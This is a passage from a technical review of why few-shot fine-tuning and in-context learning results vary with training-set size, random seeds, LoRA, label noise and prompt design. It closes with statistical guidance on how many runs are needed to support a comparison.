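Restoring the weights repaired the damage, which is good evidence that changes to them caused it. But the restoration doesn't fully explain the peak. Restoring 20% of the weights also improved the model trained on 240 unknown facts, to 59.1, so a gap of more than four points remained. Ye and colleagues also conclude that up to 90% of the weight updates are unnecessary. That figure depends on measuring each change relative to the weight's original size, which makes a tiny change to a weight near zero look very large.

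Training on 1,920 unknown facts damaged the model and taught it few of them. Afterward, it could answer only 17% of the questions it had trained on.

The design makes it hard to attribute the decline to the number of examples itself. Every run used one epoch with batches of 8, so 240 examples took 30 steps and 1,920 examples took 240 steps. The longer runs allowed the weights to move about eight times as far. Training on the same 240 facts for eight epochs would show whether the extra steps cause the decline, but Ye and colleagues don't report such a run. They do mention that the peak came at different dataset sizes for different models and training settings, as one would expect if training length matters.

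The other feature is that the training facts came from one group and the test facts from all five, whereas risk monotonicity assumes that both come from the same source. Training a model on more and more facts it doesn't know fits it to a task that differs from the test, so its decline doesn't strictly violate risk monotonicity. It is more like what happens when someone labels only the hardest emails and then tests on ordinary ones.

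Declines of this kind are a practical concern for fewer few-shot classifiers than the peak at 240 suggests, because most classification examples teach a model how to use what it knows, not new facts. They are more plausible when the labels depend on specialist knowledge that the model lacks.

### Methods that guarantee a monotone curve

A simple way to avoid declines is to keep the old model unless the new one is clearly better. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019) presents three algorithms based on this idea, which compare models trained on increasing amounts of data. One switches to the newer model only if a statistical test on validation examples supports it, and its learning curve is monotone with high probability. The other two, which use a plain comparison or cross-validation, often worked in experiments but have no such guarantee.

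A test that rarely accepts a worse model also rejects many better ones, and *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) notes that the monotone version may learn more slowly than the original. With only 16 validation examples, measured accuracy is so imprecise that the test would reject most real improvements.

Mhammedi (2020), in *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning*, does without validation data. The algorithm works through the training set one example at a time:

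1. Train a new model on the first k examples.
2. Compare its average loss on those k examples with that of the current model.
3. Switch to the new model only if its loss is lower by more than a safety margin, which allows for overfitting and chance.
4. Add the next example and repeat.

With high probability, the risk then never rises once n exceeds a modest minimum. The method also learns about as fast as the original in the long run, since its excess risk is at most three times the original's, plus a term that shrinks as n grows.

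These guarantees are of little use with few examples. For a 95% guarantee with 100 examples, Mhammedi's formula gives a margin of more than 0.6 on a loss that ranges from 0 to 1. The algorithm would almost never switch models, so its curve would be monotone mainly because it was flat. It also trains a new model for every example, so a training set of 100 requires 100 fine-tuning runs. The theory requires a bounded loss, so it applies to accuracy but not to the logarithmic loss used in fine-tuning.

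A guarantee that holds with high probability also does not quite guarantee the average. Mhammedi originally claimed both guarantees, but other researchers found a mistake in the proof. The corrected theorem allows the expected risk to rise by up to 1/nᵇ at each step, where the user chooses b. A larger b makes the permitted rise smaller but delays when the guarantee begins. For classification error, *The Shape of Learning Curves* reports a later proof that any learning method can be made monotone.

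## Whether larger models and low-rank fine-tuning are more stable

The instability first documented on BERT persists in some experiments from 2025 and 2026 but has almost disappeared from others. Some large models' scores vary by no more than a point between seeds, while other large models still work well with one seed and are useless with another. Model size and the use of LoRA don't alone determine how stable fine-tuning is, and the task, the labels and the learning rate matter at least as much.

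### How LoRA works and where chance enters

The small matrices that LoRA trains come in pairs, A and B. A layer with the frozen weight matrix W then uses

W + (α/r)BA

in place of W, where r is called the rank and α is a fixed scaling factor. In BERT-base, a typical W has 768 × 768 weights, or about 590,000. With r = 8, A is 8 × 768 and B is 768 × 8, about 12,000 weights in total. Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?*, adapted two such matrices in each of the model's 12 layers, which made about 295,000 trainable weights.

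A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model starts out behaving exactly as it did after pretraining. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the added term (α/r)BA, the gradients of the two matrices are

∇B = (α/r)GAᵀ,  ∇A = (α/r)BᵀG.

Because B starts at zero, A has no gradient and the first step changes only B. After that, A moves slowly because its gradient is proportional to B. In Subedi and colleagues' classification runs, the overall size of A stayed within 5% of its starting value for the first three epochs.

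The seed therefore determines, through A, which input features the adapter can use early in training. Suppose the text vector has two numbers, r = 1, and two classes differ only in the first number, by 1. If the seed gives A = (0.99, 0.14), the classes differ by 0.99 in the number that reaches B. If it gives A = (0.14, 0.99), they differ by only 0.14, so the first changes to B separate them much less.

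If the text vector has d numbers, r random directions capture on average r/d of the squared difference between two classes, which is about 1% for r = 8 and d = 768. The captured share varies with the seed. For a single matrix, its standard deviation is about √(2/r) times its average, which is 100% of the average at rank 2, 50% at rank 8 and 25% at rank 32. A real model has dozens of adapted matrices, so some of this variation averages out.

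Subedi and colleagues tested whether the starting directions matter by replacing the random ones with the directions in which the training texts' vectors vary most. With 64 examples and the same learning rates, BERT-base's average accuracy rose from 57.1% to 76.9% on the film reviews of SST-2 and from 44.4% to 75.1% on the news topics of AG News. The random start evidently matters most when examples are few, since on full training sets their complete method, which also readjusts A and B once during training, beat ordinary LoRA by only 0.4 points.

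LoRA also keeps the other sources of chance in fine-tuning, such as the data order.

### Runs that barely differ

In *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-14B on 200 passages of ordinary web text. Across three runs, the standard deviation of the scores was about 0.2 points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and 0.4 to 0.6 points on a programming test.

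These models had little to learn from the passages, which raised their scores by only about two points. As a control, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained on random vectors instead of text. Scores fell one to four points below those of the original models, but the standard deviations were still below one point, so a small spread in this setting does not mean that the training was useful. The reported spreads may also be unreliable, because all six three-run averages for ordinary text match the paper's single-run results to the last digit, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

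Subedi and colleagues report even less variation with far fewer examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, drawing a separate sample for each of three seeds. The accuracies were 28.5%, 28.9% and 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.19 percentage points.

That figure is probably too low. It comes from only three runs, so the true standard deviation could plausibly be as high as 1.2. If any two runs disagreed on 20% of the 1,319 test problems, with one solving a problem that the other missed, chance on individual problems alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.9.

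The same model and recipe varied more on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points at 128 examples. Removing the randomness from A did not reliably reduce the spread. Subedi and colleagues' method raised average accuracy on both tasks, but its standard deviation was 2.5 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on StrategyQA.

### Runs that differ a great deal

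In *Persuasion Index*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of RoBERTa-base, with a new classification head, to judge which of two arguments is more convincing. Over ten seeds, accuracy averaged 69.7% with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. Six runs scored between 77% and 85%, and four scored between 52% and 59%. Guessing would score about 50%. The gap between the two groups accounts for 95% of the variance, much as failed runs did in the early BERT experiments.

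The models probably trained on about 1,600 pairs of arguments, which is not a tiny training set. The full dataset has 11,650 pairs, but every accuracy is a multiple of 1/400, which suggests a test set of 400 pairs, and a related regression used 1,600 pairs.

The choice of seed also affected how strong one of the paper's comparisons looked. Gong and colleagues compared RoBERTa with a simple model that used 55 hand-designed features and scored 77.5%. Their significance test used an eleventh RoBERTa run, which scored 59.5%, so the simple model won by 18 points (p < 0.001). Four of the other ten RoBERTa runs beat the simple model. The test accounted for chance variation in the choice of test items but not in the seed.

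*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a more extreme case with a much larger model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to label Yelp reviews as positive or negative, using LoRA with the pretrained weights stored at low precision. They compared training on 10,000 correctly labeled examples with training on the same examples after flipping 40% of the labels.

| Seed | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, 40% flipped |
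|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| 22 | 94.5% | 83.5% |
| 7 | 94.0% | 27.2% |

One run showed no damage, and another ended up far worse than guessing. If 40% of labels are flipped and the flips are spread evenly, a model that learned these labels perfectly would give the right answer a probability of 0.6 and choose it every time. An error of just over 0.1 in that probability would reverse the answer. With 20% of labels flipped, the error would have to be just over 0.3.

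Most of the paper's other results come from a single seed, which makes them hard to interpret. On a question-answering task, for example, Llama-2 scored 52.2 when 30% of the training answers were wrong and 73.9 when 40% were wrong. The additional wrong answers are unlikely to have caused the higher score.

Seeds can also change behaviour that the training did not target. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama-3.2-1B on 14,624 harmless questions and answers, using LoRA and five seeds. They then gave it 440 unsafe requests. After four epochs of training, it fulfilled between 73% and 82% of them depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests.

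This nine-point range was the widest they found, and it includes some noise because the model chose words partly at random when it generated answers. That noise would have a standard deviation of at most two points, so five equally safe models would typically span less than five points. Fine-tuning made every model they tested less safe, but by varying amounts.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

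Rathor and Azzam (2026), in *How Small Can You Go?*, found that LoRA was less stable than full fine-tuning on T5-small, a 60-million-parameter model, even though LoRA changes far fewer weights. They trained the model on 5,000 examples to turn questions into database queries, with three seeds for each method, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole query matched.

| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
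|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 70.3 | 0.8 |
| LoRA, rank 2 | 31.3 | 6.3 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 49.1 | 4.2 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 55.7 | 3.6 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 58.9 | 1.3 |
| LoRA, rank 8, pretrained weights in 8 bits | 53.5 | 0.6 |

The same seed gave the best result in all seven LoRA configurations that kept the weights at normal precision. A cause shared across configurations, such as the order of the examples, fits this pattern better than lucky starting directions, which would not carry over from one rank to another because the starting matrices have different shapes. However, the spread mostly shrinks as the rank grows, as it would if starting directions mattered.

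Rathor and Azzam's headline figures come from that lucky seed, with which rank-16 LoRA scored 11.6 points below full fine-tuning. The average gap was 14.6 points. They also suggest that storing the weights at low precision stabilises training, but the evidence is weak because they ran only three seeds per method.

Every method in this experiment used the same learning rate, which may have suited full fine-tuning better. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) show how much the learning rate can matter. In October 2026 they compared full and low-rank fine-tuning on 29,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, with up to 15 seeds per combination of settings. They used an encoder (the same type of model as BERT) and a text-generating decoder, each with 400 million parameters and pretrained on the same data.

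At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by two to three points on both models. On the encoder, the gap closed when the researchers tuned the learning rates of both methods in the same way, so an experiment with one fixed learning rate can't show that LoRA itself is worse. This result concerns average accuracy, not spread.

### A LoRA curve that falls

An unsuitable learning rate can also make scores fall as the number of examples grows. Subedi and colleagues tested LoRA+, a variant of LoRA that trains matrix B with a learning rate 16 times that of matrix A. The table gives average scores over six classification tasks and three seeds with BERT-base.

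| Training examples | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.402 | 0.428 | 0.488 | 0.566 | 0.618 |
| LoRA+ | 0.459 | 0.481 | 0.438 | 0.425 | 0.415 |

With LoRA+, the model did worse with 256 examples than with 16, probably because the updates were too large. When Subedi and colleagues tried several learning rates on three of the tasks with 64 examples, LoRA+ overtook ordinary LoRA, scoring 0.636 to 0.622.

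The evaluation schedule may explain why the smallest training sets did better. Each run's score comes from its best epoch, and the batch size was 16. With 16 examples, an epoch is one step, so a run could be scored after one, two or three steps, before large steps had done much damage. With 256 examples, the first evaluation came after 16 steps. Evaluating every run after the same numbers of steps would test this explanation.

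### What separates the two groups

The experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but a model's score before fine-tuning offers one clue.

| Model and training data | Before | Average after | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 200 web passages (mathematics test) | 93.9 | 95.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 128 mathematics problems | 25.6 | 28.7 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 128 yes-or-no questions | 54.4 | 64.1 | 2.3 |
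| Llama-2-7B, 10,000 reviews, correct labels | 1.1 | 94.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, 10,000 reviews, 40% flipped | 1.1 | 68.8 | 36.5 |
| T5-small with rank-2 LoRA, 5,000 questions | 0 | 31.3 | 6.3 |
| RoBERTa-base, about 1,600 argument pairs | about 50 | 69.7 | 13.9 |

Two of the three most stable results come from models whose scores hardly changed with training. The exception is Llama-2 with correct labels, which scored 1.1% before training. That score probably reflects the format of its answers more than its ability to classify the reviews, because a pretrained model can often tell positive reviews from negative ones without answering with the expected word.

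A more general explanation is that instability depends on how close training is to the point where runs start to fail. Suppose the seed introduces a normally distributed random disturbance, and a run succeeds if its safety margin is larger than that disturbance. If the margin is three standard deviations, about one run in 700 fails. If it is a quarter of a standard deviation, 40% fail. The disturbance varies by the same amount in both cases, but it exceeds the smaller margin far more often. Anything that reduces the margin, such as oversized early updates or wrong labels, can therefore make a stable method look erratic.

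The evidence is clearest for label noise, because the Llama-2 experiment changed only the labels. With the same model, number of examples and seeds, the standard deviation rose from 0.3 points to 36.5.

The effect of a new classification head is less certain. A model with a new head has to learn what each output means, but a model that answers in words can reuse the output layer from its pretraining. Alderete and colleagues cite earlier work in which answering in words was more accurate with few examples, but the advantage shrank as the training set grew. In their own experiment, with 29,000 examples, the two methods had similar average accuracy. Answering in words didn't protect Llama-2 from collapse when the labels were noisy.

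Large models can be unstable too. A seven-billion-parameter model has the widest spread in the table, and the 35-billion-parameter model in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* was also sensitive to the seed. Larger models have often learned more about a task before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning is less likely to go wrong, but only if the task draws on that knowledge. In Subedi and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B averaged only 70.4% when fine-tuned on 64 film reviews with ordinary LoRA and a new head.

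### Combining several runs

Someone with enough compute for several fine-tuning runs can combine the resulting models. An ensemble keeps all the models and takes a vote or averages their predicted probabilities. Averaging the models' weights instead merges them into one.

Suppose a run has a 70% chance of classifying a particular text correctly. A majority vote of five independent runs gets it right 84% of the time. Two single runs disagree about this text 42% of the time, and two five-run ensembles disagree 27% of the time. But if a run has only a 30% chance of being right, voting lowers it to 16%. And if all five runs trained on the same examples, voting can't remove the effect of which examples someone happened to label.

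Voting is a poor remedy for failed runs. If 40% of runs fail, as in the RoBERTa experiment, at least three out of five fail 32% of the time, and the vote may then fail too. Keeping only the run with the best development score works better, since all five fail only 1% of the time. A hundred development examples are enough to tell a model with 80% accuracy from one with 54%. This method requires five training runs, but only one model is needed afterwards.

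Rathor and Azzam's measurements give an idea of the time and storage an ensemble would need. One rank-16 LoRA run took 187 seconds, and the trained model needed about 0.38 seconds per question. Training five such models would take almost 16 minutes, and running them one after another would take about 1.9 seconds per question. They would need little extra storage, because five sets of LoRA matrices come to less than 5% of the model's weights. But a single run of full fine-tuning took 230 seconds and scored 14.6 points higher on average, so the ensemble would need an improbably large gain to be worthwhile here.

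Weight averaging takes as much training as an ensemble, but the merged model is as fast as a single one. The method assumes that the loss stays low between the models' weights. If the models have settled in separate low-loss regions, like the BERT models that learned different rules for HANS, their average may have a high loss.

LoRA adds another problem, because averaging A and B separately across runs is not the same as averaging their product, BA. If one run ends with A = 1 and B = 2 and another with A = −1 and B = −2, both have BA = 2, but the averages of A and B are zero, so the learned change disappears. Averaging the products BA avoids this.

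Averaging checkpoints from the later part of a single run requires no additional training, only storage, and can smooth out the last few updates. But all the checkpoints share one seed and one set of examples, so averaging them can't fix a run that has already failed.

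## What happens when the examples go in the prompt

In-context learning makes it possible to measure how results change with the number of examples without any training. The labelled examples go into the prompt and the weights stay fixed. No optimiser, learning rate or new classification head is involved, so runs can't fail the way BERT's did. If results still get worse with more examples, failed training can't be the reason.

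The score can still change with the choice of examples, their order and the text around them, such as "Article:" and "Category:". The program that matches the model's answer to one of the permitted labels may also mark a correct answer wrong. Picking the model's words partly at random adds more variation, which researchers can largely remove by always taking the most likely word.

### Five models, one prompt per size

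In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) tested five models on AG News, a dataset of short news items on four topics, with zero to eight examples in the prompt. They count "shots" as total examples, not examples per class. The table gives macro-F1 on 200 test articles.

| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
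| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

GPT-4o-mini improved almost steadily with more examples, while Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B did best with none. Llama 3.1 8B needed one example to do well, but with eight it did only slightly better than with none.

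With 200 test articles, the 95% confidence interval is about four points either way for a score near 0.9 and about six for a score near 0.6. GPT-4o-mini's five-point gain could therefore be due to chance (p = 0.12), and so could its two small dips. Gemini's scores all lie within four points of each other. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that reliably detecting a four-point gain would take at least 700 test articles.

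The three Llama models changed by far more than that. Llama 3.1 8B gained 34 points with the first example and lost 28 between five and eight examples, which a small test set can't explain. But the confidence intervals cover only the variation from the choice of test articles. Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed selection of examples, so every number in the table comes from a single prompt. The drop at eight examples may happen with most sets of eight, or only with the one they used.

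They suggest the longer prompt overwhelmed the model. Eight short news items take up a tiny fraction of the 128,000 tokens (word pieces) that Llama 3.1 accepts, so an unlucky prompt seems at least as likely an explanation. They also sort the models into four types by behaviour, but three of the types contain only one model each.

The paper's explanation for Llama 3.3 70B is that a few examples lead the model to reason about them, while more examples bring it back to short answers. The paper did not test this, and its limit of 20 tokens per answer left little room for reasoning. A simpler possibility is that one, two or three examples can't cover four topics, so the prompt biases the model toward the topics it includes. That would fit the partial recovery at five examples but would not explain why Llama 4 Scout did so badly with eight.

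### A curve that changed with the parser

The Llama 3.3 70B curve also depends on the program that extracted labels from the model's answers. At five examples, the first version of this program could not find a label in 76% of the answers, and the F1 score was 0.256. A corrected version failed on 2% and gave an F1 score of 0.785. The correction moved the lowest point of the curve from five examples to two.

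The published code can't explain this correction. Both versions find "World", "Sports" or "Business" anywhere in an answer, so the new version can recover only variants of "Science/Technology", such as "Science & Technology". At five examples it recovered 148 answers, but only 51 of the test articles were about science. If all 148 were science answers, the F1 score could hardly exceed 0.5. Either different code ran or the model's answers had changed, so this curve needs to be measured again before anyone relies on its shape.

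### Redrawing the examples

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, measured how much the curve of accuracy against number of examples depends on which examples are used and their order. They picked 20 random examples, shuffled them into 20 random orders, and measured accuracy after adding each example. They repeated this with five sets of 20, so each average combines 100 curves. They tested eight models with up to 13 billion parameters on eight datasets.

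The averages rose mostly over the first eight examples and then levelled off. In the individual curves, accuracy kept jumping as far as the twentieth example, and the best score could come at any point. Someone who measured only one curve could easily find a peak or a dip that another order of the examples would not reproduce, much as single fine-tuning runs can make a real gain look like a loss.

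Schoch and Ji found that whether one example is better than none depends on the example, whereas earlier work had suggested that one helps even with a random label. With nearly every model and dataset, some single examples raised accuracy well above the score without examples, and others lowered it well below. Twenty random orders of 20 examples put about 13 different ones first, so this comparison covers roughly 64 single examples for each model and dataset. Llama 4 Scout's loss of 18 points with one example may therefore be due more to the example than to the model.

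Picking good examples in advance proved difficult. Schoch and Ji took the six examples with the best average record on QNLI and the six with the worst, and tested both groups on Llama 2 13B. Both groups gave stable scores regardless of the order of the examples. But when the prompt held more than one example, randomly selected examples beat even the group with the best record.

Some curves remain uneven even when the examples are redrawn. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five models of three to nine billion parameters with ten sets of up to 15 examples, on thousands of test items. They also avoided the parsing problem by calculating the probability of each permitted label and taking the highest, instead of reading a written answer.

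Some average scores still fell as examples were added. On MNLI, Phi-4-mini scored 0.51 with no examples, did badly with up to five, and reached 0.81 with 15. With a single example, it gave the same answer to nearly everything. On QNLI, Llama 3.1 8B did better with one "entailment" example (where the sentence does answer the question) than with none, but otherwise only got worse as examples were added. Gemma 2's scores stayed nearly level throughout. The drops are unlikely to come from one unlucky selection, because they remain after averaging over ten sets of examples.

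Sensitivity to the choice of examples also varied widely. At each model's best setting, the standard deviation between example sets was about 0.2 points for Gemma 2 on QNLI and 7.5 points for Llama 3.2 3B on SciTail, calculated from the published confidence intervals.

The label of a single example can matter as much as its content. Dikaios and colleagues measured the share of a model's answers that would have to change for its mix of labels to match the true mix. For Llama 3.2 on MNLI, this share was 26% with no examples, 28% with one entailment example and 61% with one neutral example. MNLI has three equally common classes, so the share would be 67% for a model that always gave the same answer, and one neutral example moved Llama 3.2 most of the way to that level.

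### Choice, order and format

Pecher and colleagues applied their importance score to four prompted models, usually with two examples per class in the prompt. The score compares the spread from one source of randomness with the spread from all the others. The choice of examples mattered most consistently, with an average score of 0.25 across models and datasets. Exceptions included Zephyr-7B on MRPC, where the score was −0.43.

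The choice of examples mattered less as the prompt grew. On SST-2, the score for this choice with Zephyr fell from 0.39 with two examples per class to 0.02 with ten. The decline makes sense, since one odd example has less influence among 20 than among four. At 0.02, the choice still contributed about as much spread as everything else combined.

Order mattered only in some settings. The average scores for order are nearly a mirror image of those for fine-tuning:

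| Importance of example order | Two-class datasets | Datasets with more classes |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | −0.28 | 0.16 |
| In fine-tuning | 0.25 | −0.14 |

The number of classes, rather than the length of the prompt, seems to affect how much the order of the examples matters. More classes make the prompt longer, because each class has its own examples, but adding examples per class did not consistently make order more important.

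Earlier studies had reported that prompted models are always sensitive to the order of the examples. One reason may be that these studies tested order with everything else fixed at a single setting, which can exaggerate its effect. With Flan-T5 on SST-2, that approach gave a standard deviation of 3.0 points, while averaging over many settings gave 0.9. The prompt format, meaning the wording around the examples, also matters. Order often became important again with minimal formats, especially for Flan-T5, the smallest of the four models.

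### When the prompt gets long

Longer prompts cause problems that don't arise in fine-tuning, where the model processes each example separately. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) gave four small models increasing numbers of solved mathematics problems and repeated each measurement 20 times. Accuracy rose and then declined in all four. Two versions of Qwen2.5 built for prompts of up to a million tokens maintained their accuracy with more examples, but it dropped sharply beyond 900.

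The length of the examples may matter as well as their number. Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to recognise hyperpartisan news. On full articles, its F1 score fell from 0.751 with one example per class to 0.623 with four and 0.587 with ten. The articles averaged about 735 tokens, so the prompt with ten per class contained nearly 15,000 tokens of examples. On headlines, which averaged 13 tokens, the same model reached 0.811 with nine examples per class. The two datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison only weakly suggests that length caused the drop.

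Adding as few as three worked examples to a prompt can lower a model's accuracy. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the eight-billion-parameter Ministral 3 on a set of mathematics problems. It scored 87.5% when told only to work step by step, and 68.1% when the prompt included three worked examples. The same kind of prompt raised Gemma 4's accuracy from 67.7% to 77.9%, so worked examples do not always lower accuracy.

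Whether many examples help also depends on the task and the type of model. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) used up to 128 examples in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*. On classification tasks, ordinary models improved steadily as examples were added, though the plot rescales every curve to the same spread, so it shows the direction of the change but not its size. On mathematics with worked solutions, ordinary models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, were erratic and often got worse, while models that write out their reasoning before answering mostly improved.

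The order of the examples also mattered little in classification, where results varied only slightly between random orders, but in reasoning tasks the variation grew as Chung and colleagues added examples. They arranged the same 16 geometry examples in two ways, one with smooth transitions between related problems and one with abrupt ones. GPT-5.2 solved 80.4% of the test problems with the first arrangement and 72.7% with the second.

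Capable models can improve steadily with more examples, even on unfamiliar material. In *MatheMagic* (2025), models had to work out an altered rule of arithmetic from examples alone. Averaged over five seeds, the accuracy of GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano rose steadily up to about 32 examples and then levelled off. The two smallest Qwen2.5 models learned nothing, even with 512 examples.

### What carries over to fine-tuning

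A score can fall and recover as examples are added to a prompt, even though the weights stay fixed, so a dip in a fine-tuning curve does not by itself show that training failed. A few examples can misrepresent a task whether they are in a prompt or a training set. For instance, if a task has four news topics, two examples leave out at least two of them.

Putting examples in a prompt can't show how much of a fine-tuning curve's shape comes from the examples, because the two methods respond differently to the same data. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, three examples in the prompt did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000, but with more data the fine-tuned model kept improving while the prompted one declined. A fall in the prompted curve therefore does not predict a fall in the fine-tuned curve. A smooth prompted curve doesn't rule out trouble in training either, because prompting doesn't test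 the learning rate or the number of training steps.

A more informative experiment would give both methods the same nested samples and repeat the comparison over several independent draws. If both scores dropped when the same ten examples were added, those examples would be the likely cause. If only the fine-tuned model's score dropped, that would suggest a problem with the training run, whereas a drop only in the prompted model's score would suggest a problem with the length or layout of the prompt.

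## How many runs a conclusion needs

The number of runs needed to compare two training-set sizes depends on how much scores vary between runs and on the smallest difference worth detecting. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a real difference of 5 points takes 16 runs at each size, and detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 99. Few published experiments use close to that many runs.

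### The power formula

Suppose someone makes n independent runs with 200 examples and n with 400, and compares the average scores. If individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction, because chance alone produces a difference that large in only 5% of comparisons.

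A true difference Δ of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this test only half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To pass 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, Δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) · σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs per condition:

n = 2 · 2.8² · σ²/Δ² ≈ 16σ²/Δ²

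| Standard deviation of single scores | Δ = 5 points | Δ = 3 points | Δ = 2 points | Δ = 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 4 | 11 | 25 | 99 |
| 5 points | 16 | 44 | 99 | 393 |
| 10 points | 63 | 175 | 393 | 1,570 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Verma (2026) calculated most of the middle row in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, after measuring about that row's level of variation between training runs. By this standard, most small published gains lack support, and Verma says the same of many of the book's own early results.

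The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed because it treats σ as known. A t-test, which accounts for estimating σ from the same runs, needs one or two more per condition. With nested samples, each draw of examples supplies one run at each size. The number of draws needed is then 7.85s²/Δ², where s is the standard deviation, across draws, of the difference in score between the two sizes.

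A difference can be real and still matter little to someone who will train only one model. If σ is 5 and one condition is 2 points better on average, a single run of the better condition beats a single run of the other only 61% of the time. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest calling an improvement meaningful only if the better condition wins at least 75% of such pairings. For normally distributed scores, that requires a difference of 0.95σ, which takes about 18 runs per condition to detect, whatever σ is.

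### Which standard deviation, and how well a pilot measures it

The σ in the formula is the standard deviation of final scores across independent runs. Verma warns against substituting standard deviations that are easier to get. Variation between checkpoints of one run doesn't show what another run would score, and the test set's sampling error shows only how much the score depends on the choice of test items.

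The runs also have to vary everything that the conclusion is meant to cover. A claim about what 200 examples achieve in general needs runs with different sets of 200 examples. Bouthillier and colleagues found that on RTE, even a hundred runs that differed only in their starting weights estimated the average no better than two fully independent runs. On most of their tasks, the estimates were much better when the runs varied the data and all other sources of chance in training but shared one search for good settings. A hundred such runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours when every run had its own search.

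People usually estimate σ from a small pilot, which makes the planned number of runs very uncertain. Suppose a pilot gives σ = 5, so that detecting 3 points seems to take 44 runs. The 95% confidence interval for σ then implies these ranges:

| Runs in the pilot | True σ could be | Runs per condition could be |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 to 31 | 12 to 1,700 |
| 5 | 3.0 to 14 | 16 to 360 |
| 10 | 3.4 to 9.1 | 21 to 145 |
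| 20 | 3.8 to 7.3 | 25 to 93 |

Islam's variance ratio of 71, from three runs per method, was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but adding a fourth run of each reduced it to 1.9 (p = 0.60). Even when two methods are equally variable, three runs of each give a variance ratio of 9 or more a fifth of the time.

Averages from few runs are also unreliable. On Llama-3.2-1B, Islam's method beat its main competitor by 1.1 points with one seed but by only 0.3 points when averaged over three, because the competitor's first seed was its worst.

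A lower σ reduces the number of runs needed, as does a larger Δ. Verma found that storing the weights in 4 bits during training cut σ to about a third, which reduced the runs needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7. That would be an unusually easy saving, but anyone hoping to repeat it should first measure both standard deviations with more than a handful of runs.

### The best of many runs

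Some papers report the best of several runs instead of the average. The result then depends on the number of runs, since the highest of 100 scores is usually higher than the highest of five. *Show Your Work* (Dodge and others, 2019) introduced a measure that makes this dependence explicit. The measure, called *expected validation performance*, is the score to expect from the best of x runs on validation (development) data.

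The calculation needs no extra runs. The best of x runs scores at most v only if all x of them do, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ˣ. With N observed scores, sorted from lowest to highest, the estimate is

Σ vᵢ · [(i/N)ˣ − ((i − 1)/N)ˣ].

In an invented example, five runs score 53, 66, 68, 70 and 71. Their average, 65.6, is the expected score of a single run. To estimate the expected best of two runs, the formula weights the scores by 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, which gives 68.8. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is biased and found that it tends to be too low. The formula allows both runs in a pair to be the same run. Averaging the higher score over all pairs of different runs gives 69.6.

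Which of two methods scores higher can depend on how many hyperparameter settings are tried for each. In *Show Your Work*, logistic regression had a higher expected score than a neural network on a film-review task when fewer than 10 settings were tried, but the neural network had the higher expected score when more were tried.

Dodge and colleagues applied the measure to their grids of BERT runs and found that expected validation performance was still rising after hundreds of runs. Their best run on RTE scored 77.3, about seven points above earlier published results for the same model. On MRPC, their best BERT run scored 91.4, beating the published 90.9 for RoBERTa, a newer model. These best scores don't show how a typical run performs. The corrected RTE runs of Zhang and colleagues averaged 69.5 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the best of several hundred such runs would score about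 77 by chance.

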